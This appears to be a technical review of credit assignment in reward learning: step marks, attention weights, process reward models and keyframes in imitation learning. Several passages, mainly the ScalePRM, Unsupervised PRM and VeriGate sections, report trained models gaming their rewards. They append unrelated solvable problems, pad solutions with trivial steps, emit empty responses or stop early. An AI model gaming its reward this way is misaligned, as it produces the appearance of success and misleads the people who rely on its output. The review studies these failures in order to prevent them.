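Karalus uses marked steps to train the reward model itself. The method first needs an estimate of which steps the model currently depends on. It makes $N=16$ copies of each step's data, adds a little random noise to each copy and calculates how steeply the predicted reward changes with every reading. Averaging over the noisy copies, a technique called SmoothGrad, gives a steadier result than a single gradient. If $x_t$ holds the state and action at step $t$, $j$ runs over the individual readings and $\epsilon_i$ is the noise, the importance of the step is

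$$\xi_t=\sum_j\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial \hat r(x_t+\epsilon_i)}{\partial x_{t,j}}\right|$$

A second loss compares this importance with the person's mark $e_t$, which is 1 for a decisive step and 0 otherwise:

$$L_{\text{mark}}=-\sum_t\Big[e_t\log s(\xi_t)+(1-e_t)\log\big(1-s(\xi_t)\big)\Big]$$

The function $s$ is the sigmoid, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Karalus also smooths the marks, replacing 1 with a slightly smaller number and 0 with a slightly larger one, so that training tolerates imprecise marks. Smoothing also limits the steepness, because with a plain 1 the loss at a marked step would keep falling as $\xi_t$ grew. With 0.9, for example, the loss is lowest at $\xi_t=\ln 9\approx 2.2$. At an unmarked step the loss is lowest at $\xi_t=0$, where the reward does not respond to small changes. A third term, the sparsity term, penalizes the sum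 of all the $\xi_t$, on the assumption that people find only a few steps important. The complete loss is the usual preference loss plus 0.25 times the mark loss and 0.23 times the sparsity term.

Because of the sum over $j$, a reward that changes sharply with the gripper reading satisfies the mark just as well as one that changes sharply with the cup's position. The loss also controls only how sensitive the reward is at a step, so the preferences have to determine whether the reward there should be high or low.

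Karalus tested the method on three simulated walking and running robots, with 700 comparisons each and ten runs per condition. The baseline was PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm that learns a reward from comparisons while the policy trains. Average learning curves were higher with marks on all three robots, but the difference exceeded the statistical uncertainty only for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Both methods reached the same final performance, so the benefit was faster learning. When Karalus simulated five kinds of human error in the preferences, the marks still sped up learning in several cases and slowed it in none.

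No person marked anything in these experiments. Karalus took the preferences from the true reward and generated the marks by applying Integrated Gradients to a policy trained in advance. Integrated Gradients is a saliency method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The marks therefore show which steps a competent network was sensitive to, without the omissions and inconsistencies of human marks. Karalus ran no random-highlight control, so it is unclear whether the positions of the marks mattered or whether any sparse pattern would have worked. The results support using marks to learn faster from the same comparisons, but they provide no evidence about causal confusion because no test placed a spurious correlate at a marked step.

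### Attention weights in place of a mark

Marking steps takes more mental effort than choosing a clip, as Karalus acknowledges. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, let the reward model work out the important steps from the preferences alone. A transformer, a network built from attention layers, produces a reward $\hat r_t$ and a weight $w_t$ for each of the $H$ steps in a clip. The Bradley–Terry formula then uses the weighted sum in place of the plain one:

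$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t\,\hat r_t,\qquad w_t=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\mathrm{softmax}\big(\langle q_i,k_1\rangle,\dots,\langle q_i,k_H\rangle\big)_t$$

The network computes the vectors $q_i$ and $k_t$, called queries and keys, from its internal description of each step. A larger product $\langle q_i,k_t\rangle$ gives step $t$ more weight. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the whole clip, but the reward at a step depends only on that step and the ones before it.

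Kim and colleagues labelled the comparisons themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per task. In a set of mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, policies trained with their reward model averaged 49.4 points, compared with 20.2 for a standard reward model, 24.3 for an older kind of network with memory, and 58.8 for the true task reward. Policies trained with their model also averaged higher scores than those trained with the standard one on walking and hopping tasks (83.7 against 62.4) and on robot-arm tasks (74.7 against 72.8).

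These gains cannot be credited to the weights alone, because the new model also differs from the standard one in its architecture and its access to earlier steps, and Kim and colleagues did not run the same transformer with equal weights. Access to earlier steps clearly matters in one of their demonstrations, a double backflip, because the reward has to depend on how many rotations have already happened.

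The preferences also constrain only the products $w_t\hat r_t$, while the policy trains on $\hat r_t$ without the weight. Suppose a clip has two steps, which contribute 0.6 and 0.2 to its score. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 produce these contributions, but so do weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. In the second case, the policy gets a higher reward for the step that contributed less to the judgement. Other clips will usually narrow the choice, since one network produces all the weights and rewards. Even so, the preference loss adjusts $\hat r_t$ in proportion to $w_t$, so rewards at low-weight steps get the weakest training signal, and the policy still receives them in full.

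The same experiments give reason for caution about simulated preferences, which most of the other studies rely on. The standard model averaged 79.6 on walking and hopping with labels from a program that compared true rewards, 17 points more than with human labels. The program's labels often differed from the human ones. In one maze comparison, the program chose the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, while the person chose the other clip because the robot in the first was lying on its back.

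Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, take their weights from a network that never sees a preference. It is a world model, which learns to predict the next state from the states and actions so far. After an episode segment has ended, they read off how much attention weight $\alpha_t$ each step received in predicting the final state. They then divide the segment's predicted total reward $\hat G$ in these proportions and train the reward model towards the result:

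$$L=L_{\text{preference}}+\lambda\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t-\alpha_t\hat G\big)^2$$

In a segment of 50 steps, an equal share would be 2% of the total, while a step with an attention weight of 0.2 has a target of 20%. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the method as placing these weights inside the Bradley–Terry sum, as in Preference Transformer, but Verma and Metcalf leave that formula unchanged and use the weights only in the second term.

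With simulated preferences, the method raised normalized success on robot-arm tasks from PEBBLE's 0.56 to 0.66, and normalized return on walking and running tasks from 0.48 to 0.59. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. Verma and Metcalf also tried equal shares, $\alpha_t=1/T$, which did about as well as PEBBLE and sometimes slightly better, so the uneven weights contributed to the improvement. However, equal shares also push the reward towards a constant within each segment, which could itself hold back learning. Shuffling the uneven weights across the steps would be a stricter control.

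They reason that people judge behaviour by a few steps that sum it up, that those steps are the most useful for predicting what follows, and that attention weights identify them. The weak point, which they list among their limitations, is that states that matter to the world model may not matter to a given person. In one of their experiments, they made $\lambda$ so large that the preferences no longer counted, and the policy learned nothing useful, which shows that the weights do not specify the task on their own.

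An earlier version of the idea also used gradients. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a separate classifier that takes both clips as input and predicts which one the person prefers. The gradient of that prediction with respect to each step shows how strongly the step affected it. They forced the gradients in the rejected clip to be negative, then pushed the pattern of rewards across the two clips towards the pattern of gradients. Looking at both clips together helps when a person chooses an unremarkable clip only because the other one ends in a crash, in which case nothing in the chosen clip deserves special credit.

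They combined this term with attention weights from a prediction model, and computed both from simple descriptions such as "at the top edge" instead of raw observations. In an eight-by-eight grid with a simulated teacher, the combination recovered a reward with the right structure from 40 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 96. Both methods failed with clips of three or five steps. The test shows that the combination can save comparisons in a very simple world, but it is too small to show much about the gradients.

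Language models face an extreme form of the problem, because a reward model usually gives one score to a whole answer of several hundred tokens, the words or word pieces that the model writes. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide this score by the reward model's own attention. They take the last layer, average over its attention heads (parallel sets of weights) and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 over the answer. If the answer ends at token $C$ with a score of $r_C$, the reward for token $t$ is

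$$R_t=\beta\,\alpha_t\,r_C+(1-\beta)\,\mathbf 1[t=C]\,r_C$$

where $\mathbf 1[t=C]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere, and $\beta$ sets how much of the score to spread out. Adding up the rewards always gives $r_C$. Chan and colleagues use this to prove that, without discounting of later rewards, a policy that is optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the old one.

The proof limits the damage that bad weights can do. If attention falls on the wrong words, learning may slow down, but the best answer under the reward model stays the same. Verma and Metcalf's method lacks this protection because its weights shape the reward function itself, which then scores new episodes. Since Chan and colleagues' redistribution leaves the best answer unchanged, it also cannot repair a reward model that relies on a spurious correlate. They warn that faster optimization might increase reward hacking,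 though they did not see this in their experiments.

They also compared their method with equal shares, using the average reward during training:

| Task | Score at the end only | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Attention clearly helped with the film reviews, where splitting the reward equally did worse than not redistributing it. For summaries, the differences were within the statistical uncertainty. In dialogue, equal splitting achieved about 86% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from spreading reward across the answer and little from choosing which words to reward. An automatic judge preferred the attention method's dialogue answers to those from ordinary training 69% of the time, but that comparison didn't include equal splitting.

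### Whether attention shows what drove the output

All these methods assume that the steps or words with large attention weights caused the judgement. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often do not match direct measures of importance, which makes this assumption doubtful.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation, and that Jain and Wallace had found their alternative weights by changing them for one example at a time without changing the rest of the network. Attention weights and the rest of a network learn together, so a fair test has to train a complete alternative model. Wiegreffe and Pinter could train models that made similar predictions with different weights, but those weights were less useful when they trained a simpler network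 around them and kept the weights fixed. They also proposed comparing a model with one that gives every word the same weight. If the two do equally well, the attention weights explain little, and this was the case for some of the datasets. *The elephant in the interpretability room* instead recommends saliency methods for finding which inputs mattered, since they were designed for that purpose.

The reply defends attention as one plausible account of how a model works. Using attention weights to divide a reward requires a stronger claim, that the weights are proportional to each step's effect. They may not be, because an attention layer multiplies each weight by a value computed from that position and adds up the results. Suppose the first word of an answer has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and the second has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The output is 0.5, all of it from the second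 word, but dividing the reward by attention weight would give 90% of it to the first.

Preference Transformer avoids this error because it multiplies each weight directly by the reward and then sums the products, so $w_t\hat r_t$ is exactly what step $t$ adds to the clip's score. But $\hat r_t$ also depends on earlier steps, so a large contribution at step 60 may be due to something at step 20. The weights of Chan and colleagues have both problems, because the values differ and, by the last layer, the network's description of each word already includes information from other words.

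Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, encountered the mismatch in practice. Their method, AttentionPO, builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model straight from comparisons and counts every token equally. AttentionPO first asks the model which of two answers is better and records the attention from its one-token verdict back to each token of the answers. It does this twice with the answers in swapped order and averages the weights $a_t$. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ then has the score

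$$\beta\,|y|\sum_{t}a_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ here is a constant that controls how far the two may differ. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other.

In one of the two models that Huang and colleagues trained, the first token received 12.6% of the attention, about thirty times an equal share in answers of that length. They inspected these openings and found mostly stock phrases of little importance. Transformers commonly place large weights on the first token whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink, so Huang and colleagues reset the first token to an equal share. After this, most of the tokens with the highest average weight in that model were words such as "Yes", "No"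 and "True". Those words may well decide which response is better when a question has a yes-or-no answer, but elsewhere they may receive attention only because they resemble a verdict.

With this correction, AttentionPO beat SimPO, a strong method that weights tokens equally, by up to 4% on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The weights can evidently help training, but the researchers had to recognize that the largest one did not measure importance and remove it by hand.

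Gradients avoid the arithmetic problem because they directly measure how small changes affect the output. They introduce a different risk in Verma and Metcalf's 2022 method. If the classifier predicts preferences from a blinking lamp, its gradients will correctly point to the lamp, and the extra loss will then train the reward model to assign reward based on it. Accurate gradients therefore pass on the classifier's mistakes. A person's mark can correct these mistakes because it comes from outside the network.

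### Predictable and striking events

An event can attract credit merely because it is a good predictor. Verma and Metcalf wrote in 2022 that a prediction model's attention to a past state reflects how often that state occurs together with the one being predicted. They considered this an advantage because they defined important states as those a policy visits often. But spurious correlates also occur together with success, so they can attract attention too.

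Suppose a warning light comes on shortly before an automatic door opens, and a robot's task is to get through the door. The light predicts the open door very well, so a world model might give the step with the light an attention weight of 0.6. If the predicted total reward for the segment is 10, the target reward for that step is 6. A robot that can set off the light without going through the door can then collect most of the reward repeatedly. Comparisons that include such behaviour would push the reward back down, but a dataset of mostly successful episodes contains few of them.

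Striking events can also get undeserved credit because of how people judge. Kim and colleagues justify unequal weights with Daniel Kahneman's finding that people judge an experience by a few remarkable moments. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the same work for a weighted sum of the same form, but its weights come from expert behaviour rather than attention. Kahneman's finding gives reason to expect that a few moments dominate a judgement, but not that those moments caused the good or bad outcome. For example, a loud crash may decide a viewer's preference even though the mistake came twenty steps earlier. A model that puts its weight on the crash then describes the viewer's judgement correctly but does little to help the policy avoid the mistake.

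Plots of attention weights cannot show whether this has happened. Kim and colleagues show that the weights in the maze rise when the robot turns towards the goal or flips onto its back. *PrefMMT* (2024), a successor with separate attention for states and actions, presents similar plots as evidence that the weights capture what influenced human judgement. But flipping over is both striking and bad, so a high weight on it could reflect either what caught people's attention or what mattered to the task. Kim and colleagues could have distinguished the two by adding a striking event that was irrelevant to the task, but they did not.

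A September 2026 result suggests that attention across time can make such confusion more likely. *PreferenceFlow* steers a robot with a network that scores its possible actions. The network learns from pairs of actions, in which the person's action counts as better than the robot's. When the network scored each action separately, the robot succeeded in 90.5% of trials on average over four tasks. Adding attention between the actions in a sequence lowered this to 77%. In a control that randomly reversed the preferences to test whether the labels mattered, success was 63.5%.

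*PreferenceFlow* offers the explanation that attention over a whole sequence let the network recognize the style in which people control a robot. That style appears in every preferred action in the training pairs, whether or not it makes the action better. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiment compared two architectures without examining what either had learned. Pairs of human actions, one good and one bad, would test it, because the actions would differ in quality but not in style.

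## Step labels and marked text spans in language model training

A language model usually writes out its reasoning in steps when it solves a maths problem. People can label each step right or wrong, much as they might mark the decisive time steps in a robot's episode. A process reward model learns from these labels to score every step of a solution, not only the final answer.

Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in 2022. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, still the most widely used dataset of step labels. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that it required 800,000 human labels to cover only 12,000 problems.

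A step label carries more information than a bare mark because it gives a verdict as well as a location, but it doesn't give the reason for the verdict.

### From step labels to a reward

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe the standard training objective. For each solution of $T$ steps, the dataset records the position $j$ of the first wrong step, because it is often unclear what "correct" would mean after a mistake. The scorer reads the problem and the steps so far and outputs $r_t$, the probability that step $t$ is correct. Training maximizes

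$$\log p(j)=\sum_{t<j}\log r_t+\mathbf 1[j\le T]\,\log(1-r_j)$$

where $j=T+1$ means that the solution has no error. Suppose the third step is the first wrong one and the scorer gives the first three steps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability of the recorded label is then $0.9\times0.8\times0.7\approx0.50$, and training pushes it towards 1. Any feature of the text that separates good steps from bad ones helps, whether it is valid algebra or the orderly phrasing that tends to accompany valid algebra.

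The scores then have to enter reinforcement learning. Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem. Solution $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes every token of a solution more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When a program checks the final answer, the reward $R_i$ is 1 or 0. A process reward model scores each step, so developers must either combine the scores into one number or give each step its own advantage.

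### Where step labels come from in 2026

Because human labels are expensive, most later work generates them automatically. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, list the main alternatives: automatic checks, signals derived from the final answer, a model's own uncertainty, and rollouts. In a rollout, a model finishes the solution from a given step, and the step's label depends on whether the continuations reach the right answer. The label therefore measures how promising the step is, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct.

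Deng and colleagues take their labels from inside a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. They give a step a high score when the model assigns high total probability to the subnetworks it selects and that total varies little within the step. They then train a separate scorer to predict these scores from the text. When they used it to find the weakest step in a solution and have the model rewrite from there, it beat two other automatically trained scorers in 29 of 30 settings and tied in one. But they chose the formula by checking which internal signals agreed with existing process reward models, so it may inherit some of those models' biases.

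Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, score a solution from the model's hidden states and attention weights. They also ran something close to a random-highlight control, in which shuffling the attention information lowered the scorer's accuracy at ranking right solutions above wrong ones from 78.6% to 62.5%. However, part of the scorer's training had taught it to give lower scores to solutions with scrambled attention. Without that part, it ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly with real attention and 76.2% with shuffled attention. Most of the drop therefore came from that part of the training, and the attention pattern itself contributed little to the ranking.

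Step scorers have also spread beyond maths. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) cites versions for code, finance and web agents, and a method for correcting their length bias.

### Appended problems, extra steps and single steps

Rahman and colleagues label each step by majority vote among 16 independent checks by a language model. The labels agreed with the researchers' own blind annotations on 89% of 788 steps. Their best scorer explains its verdict on every step and then gives a final verdict on the whole solution. A maths model trained with this final verdict as its reward averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking its answers against the known ones.

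That success depended on strict rules about format. Without them, the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the test benchmarks fell almost to zero. The model had learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve, and the scorer based its score on the appended problem. Training with a scorer that gave only a final verdict, without judging steps, also collapsed, but not until about update 400. Rahman and colleagues fixed this by giving no reward unless the solution contained exactly one answer and nothing after it.

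They then tried adding the step verdicts to the reward. If the scorer approves $k$ of $n$ steps and the final verdict $y$ is 1 or 0, the reward is

$$R=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

This was the worst of the four formulations they tried. The training curves show the reward and the number of steps rising together. The model solved one problem in 19 steps at update 80 but took 39 by update 270, spreading simple additions over several lines.

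For example, when a model makes an error in the last of four steps and gets the wrong answer, averaging the step scores gives a reward of $0.4\times3/4=0.30$. If it makes the same error but first adds 16 trivial, correct steps, the scorer approves 19 of 20 steps and the reward rises to 0.38. GRPO compares solutions only with others in their group, so this small increase can matter as much as the 0.6 for a right answer. If these two failed attempts form a group, their mean reward is 0.34 and their standard deviation is 0.04, so their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for a wrong and a right answer. Padding can therefore receive the full training signal on problems that the model cannot yet solve.

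Other ways of combining the scores create other incentives. In this table, the scorer makes no mistakes, and the rewards come from the step scores alone:

| Combination of step scores | Four steps, last one wrong | With 16 easy steps added | Stopped after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging the step scores rewards both padding and stopping early, but the format rule gave unfinished solutions no reward, so only padding was still rewarded. Taking the minimum score instead makes padding useless but strongly rewards stopping early.

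The third failure in *ScalePRM* came from a method by Zha and colleagues. In a solution of $K$ steps, the method gives each correct step $1/K$ and each wrong step $-1/K$. It standardizes these rewards across all steps in the group, then assigns each step the sum of its own standardized reward and those of all later steps. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the model learned to put its entire solution in a single step.

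Suppose a group consists of two flawless solutions, one written as a single step and the other as four. The single step earns 1 and each of the four earns 0.25. Over the five steps, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the single step gets an advantage of +2. The four steps get −0.5 each, which adds up to −2 for the first of them. Training discourages a correct solution because it has more steps. This signal makes up only a fifth of the total advantage, but when all the answers are right, the rest of the advantage is zero.

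Step verdicts did help when Rahman and colleagues kept the training signal only where a step's verdict agreed with the outcome, so that correct steps in failed solutions were not punished. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks to 44.0%, from 41.1% with the final verdict alone. But without a penalty on step count, this method lengthened solutions even more, because the scorer found few of the errors in very long ones.

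### How the labels shape the hacking

The arithmetic above explains failures in which the scorer is right about every step. A scorer can also misjudge steps because it has learned what good ones look like. Gadetsky and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of failure by training two scorers from the same language model on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels, while the other learned, without labels, to predict error positions that the original language model rated as plausible when given about 13 solutions at once.

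The two scorers did about equally well at picking the best of eight answers, with average accuracy over three benchmarks of 60.0% for the human-label scorer and 60.1% for the other. They behaved very differently in reinforcement learning, where the reward was roughly the minimum of the step scores. For one maths model, training on the human-label scorer collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. The same model trained to the end on the other scorer and reached 82.9% on the MATH-500 benchmark, against 80.1% with a reward for correct answers. As with the robot rewards of Tien and colleagues, accuracy on recorded examples did not predict what would happen once a policy maximized the score.

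With a general-purpose model of the same size, both rewards failed. Under the human-label scorer, responses shrank to little more than line breaks after about 30 iterations, and the scorer wrongly gave them around 0.65. Under the other scorer, the failure was milder and came at about iteration 100. Asked for the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7|=3$, the model correctly split the equation into two cases and stopped, which earned 0.99. That score was accurate for the opening step alone, but taking the minimum over step scores rewarded the model for stopping there.

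To find out where the difference came from, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third scorer with the same supervised method as the human-label scorer, but on labels produced by the unsupervised scorer. The empty responses disappeared, and the policy instead wrote its complete solution as one long step. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a scorer's susceptibility to a particular type of reward hacking comes mainly from the pattern of the labels and less from the training procedure.

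The comparison supports this for empty responses, since only the labels changed. The training procedure may still matter, because the two scorers with the same labelling pattern led to different behaviour. One policy stopped after an opening step, while the other wrote out the whole solution. The test also used only one policy model and does not show which regularity in the human labels made empty text look correct.

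Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not reliably help either. One smaller model trained with the human-label scorer collapsed earlier with the extra reward than without it.

### Which changes move the score

Editing one aspect of a solution at a time shows more directly what a scorer responds to. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack* for two publicly available process reward models, Skywork and Qwen. A good scorer should give the same score when only the wording changes and a much lower score when the logic is broken.

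| Change to the solution | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, or more or fewer words | Usually moves by less than 0.1 | Usually moves by less than 0.1 |
| Same solution, unrelated question | Typically falls by about 0.8 | Barely changes |
| False assumptions inserted | Varied, generally weak drop | Falls by about 1 in some cases, barely changes in many others |

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that these models may detect fluent reasoning rather than correct reasoning. The first row complicates that interpretation, since paraphrasing has little effect on either scorer's results.

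Qwen may have learned to judge whether each step follows from the previous ones. In ordinary training data, nearly every solution addresses the question printed above it, so "follows from the previous step" and "helps answer this question" predict almost the same labels. Both features also lie within the labelled step, just as the cup and the gripper share a marked time step, so the label cannot separate them. Solutions paired with the wrong question and labelled as wrong would separate them. A scorer that ignores the question would also be easy to fool with an appended problem, although Rahman and colleagues used a different scorer and did not test this explanation.

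### Tying step rewards to the goal

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a problem with rewarding intermediate progress, which is tempting when a task is long and success is rare. If a web agent earns points each time it fills in a form field, reaches the review page or submits the form, it can collect points by filling in fields repeatedly and never submit. Verma presents this as a general pattern, but observed a similar failure in an agent that searches for answers to questions. When its rewards were simply added together, the agent supported its answers with retrieved text more often and searched more efficiently, but fewer of its answers were right.

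The remedy is a gate, which pays the auxiliary rewards only if the agent achieves the goal:

$$R=R_{\text{goal}}+g(R_{\text{goal}})\,R_{\text{aux}}$$

The gate $g$ is close to 0 when the agent fails and rises when it succeeds, so an agent that fills in fields without submitting now gets almost no reward for them. The gate does not limit how much reward a successful agent can collect, so an agent could still gain by filling in the same field fifty times and then submitting. Verma's scheme addresses this separately by penalizing repeated actions and rewarding a field only when it contains the right value.

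The gate has a drawback early in training. If an agent succeeds in 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains no success about 92% of the time. Every auxiliary reward in such a group is zero, so the agent learns nothing about which failure came closest to success. Verma therefore keeps some signals outside the gate. Valid commands, safe behaviour, the penalty for repetition, and progress that a program can confirm from the state of the page all count from the start. Rewards for efficiency stay behind the gate, which can be partly open in the early stages.

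Groups without a single success are common in maths as well. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that a small model failed every sampled attempt on 45.6% of problems in the MATH dataset and 82.9% in a harder set. After one pass of GRPO training, it still failed every attempt on 39.9% and 78.2%, respectively.

VeriGate uses step scores only when every attempt in the group fails, whereas Verma's method gives auxiliary rewards when the agent succeeds. If some answers are right and others wrong, VeriGate's training signal depends on the answer check alone. When every attempt fails, each step receives the sum of its own score and all later scores in the solution, standardized across the group.

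For the small model, average accuracy over the six benchmarks was:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, used only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step signal without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from the gate. Without it, both uses of step scores did worse than ignoring the steps. VeriGate beats the plain answer check by 3.0 percentage points for the small model and 1.6 for a larger one. About 70% of the small model's gain comes from a single benchmark.

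Agrawal and colleagues also used a second process reward model to score solutions to very hard problems. Solutions from the policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the scorer used in training and 0.03 under the second model. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The smaller gap is good evidence that VeriGate reduced reward hacking, but both policies solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so its higher scores under the second model had not yet led to more correct answers.

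The VeriGate paper proves that the method is immune to tricks that shift or rescale all the summed scores in a group equally. The proof does not cover padding a single solution. Suppose one failed solution has step scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and another has 19 ones followed by a 0. The summed scores run from 3 down to 0 in the short solution and from 19 down to 0 in the long one, and their overall mean is about 8.2. Every step of the short solution then has a negative advantage, while the first 11 steps of the padded one have a positive advantage. The gate limits the incentive to pad to problems on which every attempt fails, but for the small model these were still a large share of the training set.

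### Rewriting the passages people dislike

People can mark the passages they dislike in an open-ended answer even when there is no reference answer to check it against. CH-Wang and colleagues turned such marks into training data by having the language model revise its own answers. The model receives an annotator's marks and the reasons for them, then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and leaves the liked passages unchanged. An answer with five disliked passages yields six versions, including the original, and each consecutive pair becomes a training comparison in which the later version counts as better.

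Suppose an annotator dislikes the sentence "This is certainly the best restaurant in town" because it overstates the evidence. A method that only lowers the reward of the marked words could teach the model to avoid superlatives, restaurants or short sentences. Now suppose the model rewrites the sentence as "Several reviewers call this the best restaurant in town". Both versions mention the restaurant, contain the superlative and put the claim in the same place, so none of these features can explain why the annotator prefers the rewrite. The rewrite differs by attributing the claim to reviewers. Like the empty-gripper clip in the robot example, this pair holds the correlated features fixed and changes the one that mattered to the annotator.

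DPO, the method that AttentionPO builds on, compares how much training has raised the probability of the original and edited versions of an answer, token by token. Before the edit, the words and their context are identical, so their contributions cancel exactly. After it, the words are the same but the earlier context differs, so their contributions nearly cancel. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the words that changed. Two independently written answers differ almost everywhere, so training could credit any of those differences for one answer being preferred.

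Some features that merely correlate with quality still differ between the original and edited text. The second restaurant sentence is better attributed, but it is also longer, and if most rewrites add words, the model may learn to prefer length. The preferred version has also always gone through one more revision, so any pattern the rewriting model tends to introduce would appear in every preferred text, like the human control style in *PreferenceFlow*. No one checked that every edit was an improvement.

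CH-Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of training pair. Four people judged the resulting models in 263 pairwise comparisons, summarized as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Preferences between two whole answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
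| Original answer and complete rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Neighbouring versions, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Neighbouring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The full method scores 169 points higher than whole-answer preferences, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 73% of direct comparisons. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, but an automatic judge found a lead of 253 points over 2,898 comparisons. Adding marks and reasons to a preference took only 36 seconds more per pair of answers (455 seconds instead of 419), because annotators spent most of the time reading.

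The comparison is uneven in two ways. The models trained on edits had first learned to imitate the finished rewrites, while the model trained on whole-answer preferences had not. This probably explains little, since imitation alone scored 1377, slightly below the original model. The training losses also differed. In validation tests, DPO worked better for whole answers, and a variant designed for very similar pairs worked better for edits. DPO sometimes made the model break down completely when it was trained on neighbouring versions.

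The results support marking and rewriting more strongly than they support the idea that it works because of single edits. Complete rewrites, which change every disliked passage at once, scored 22 points lower than the chain of single edits, but the difference is not statistically significant. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test controls in which the model rewrote randomly chosen passages or revised its answers without any marks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the places people marked and how much from giving the model a second attempt.

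## Key moments in imitation learning

A recording of an expert contains clues about which moments mattered, even when nobody has marked them. A driver who has held the brake for a minute and then presses the accelerator is responding to something, so the frame where the action changes probably matters more than those before it. Some imitation methods find such frames automatically and give them extra weight in training. Others show the policy a few key frames from its past, or treat a person taking over from a robot as a sign that the moment is important.

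### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* traces many failures of behaviour cloning to this habit of repeating the last action, and gives two conditions for it: successive actions are strongly correlated, and the policy can recover past actions from its input. Video meets the second condition even if no action appears on the screen, because consecutive frames show how the car is moving.

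Suppose a recording lasts 100 steps. The driver waits at a red light for 40 steps (action 0), drives for 40 (action 1) and stops for the last 20 (action 0), so the action changes at only two steps. A policy that repeats the last action is wrong at those two steps and has a mean squared error of 0.02. A second policy bases its action on the traffic light but misreads it at three steps, so its error is 0.03. Training to minimize this error selects the copying policy. On the road, the copying policy starts at rest and never moves, while the second policy's mistakes last one step each.

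Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, express this as an inequality. Copying wins when

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathcal D}(\theta^{R*})>\epsilon_{CP}$$

The left side is the error, on the demonstrations $\mathcal D$, of the policy that would earn the highest reward in use. On the right, $\epsilon_{CP}$ is the fraction of frames that are change points, where even the best copying policy fails, with each failure counted as an error of 1. In the example, 0.03 is greater than 0.02. Copying becomes more attractive as changes get rarer, images get harder to interpret, or demonstrations get noisier. Wen and colleagues don't regard the inequality as rigorous, since a third policy might beat copying on both error and reward.

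*Fighting Copycat Agents* also measured the effect. For six simulated robots, it trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. The cloned policies were easier to predict than the expert for all six. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the prediction error was 0.098 for the expert and 0.030 for the clone, and some clones never started to move. The more a clone's predictability exceeded the expert's, the lower its reward tended to be.

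### Weighting the change points

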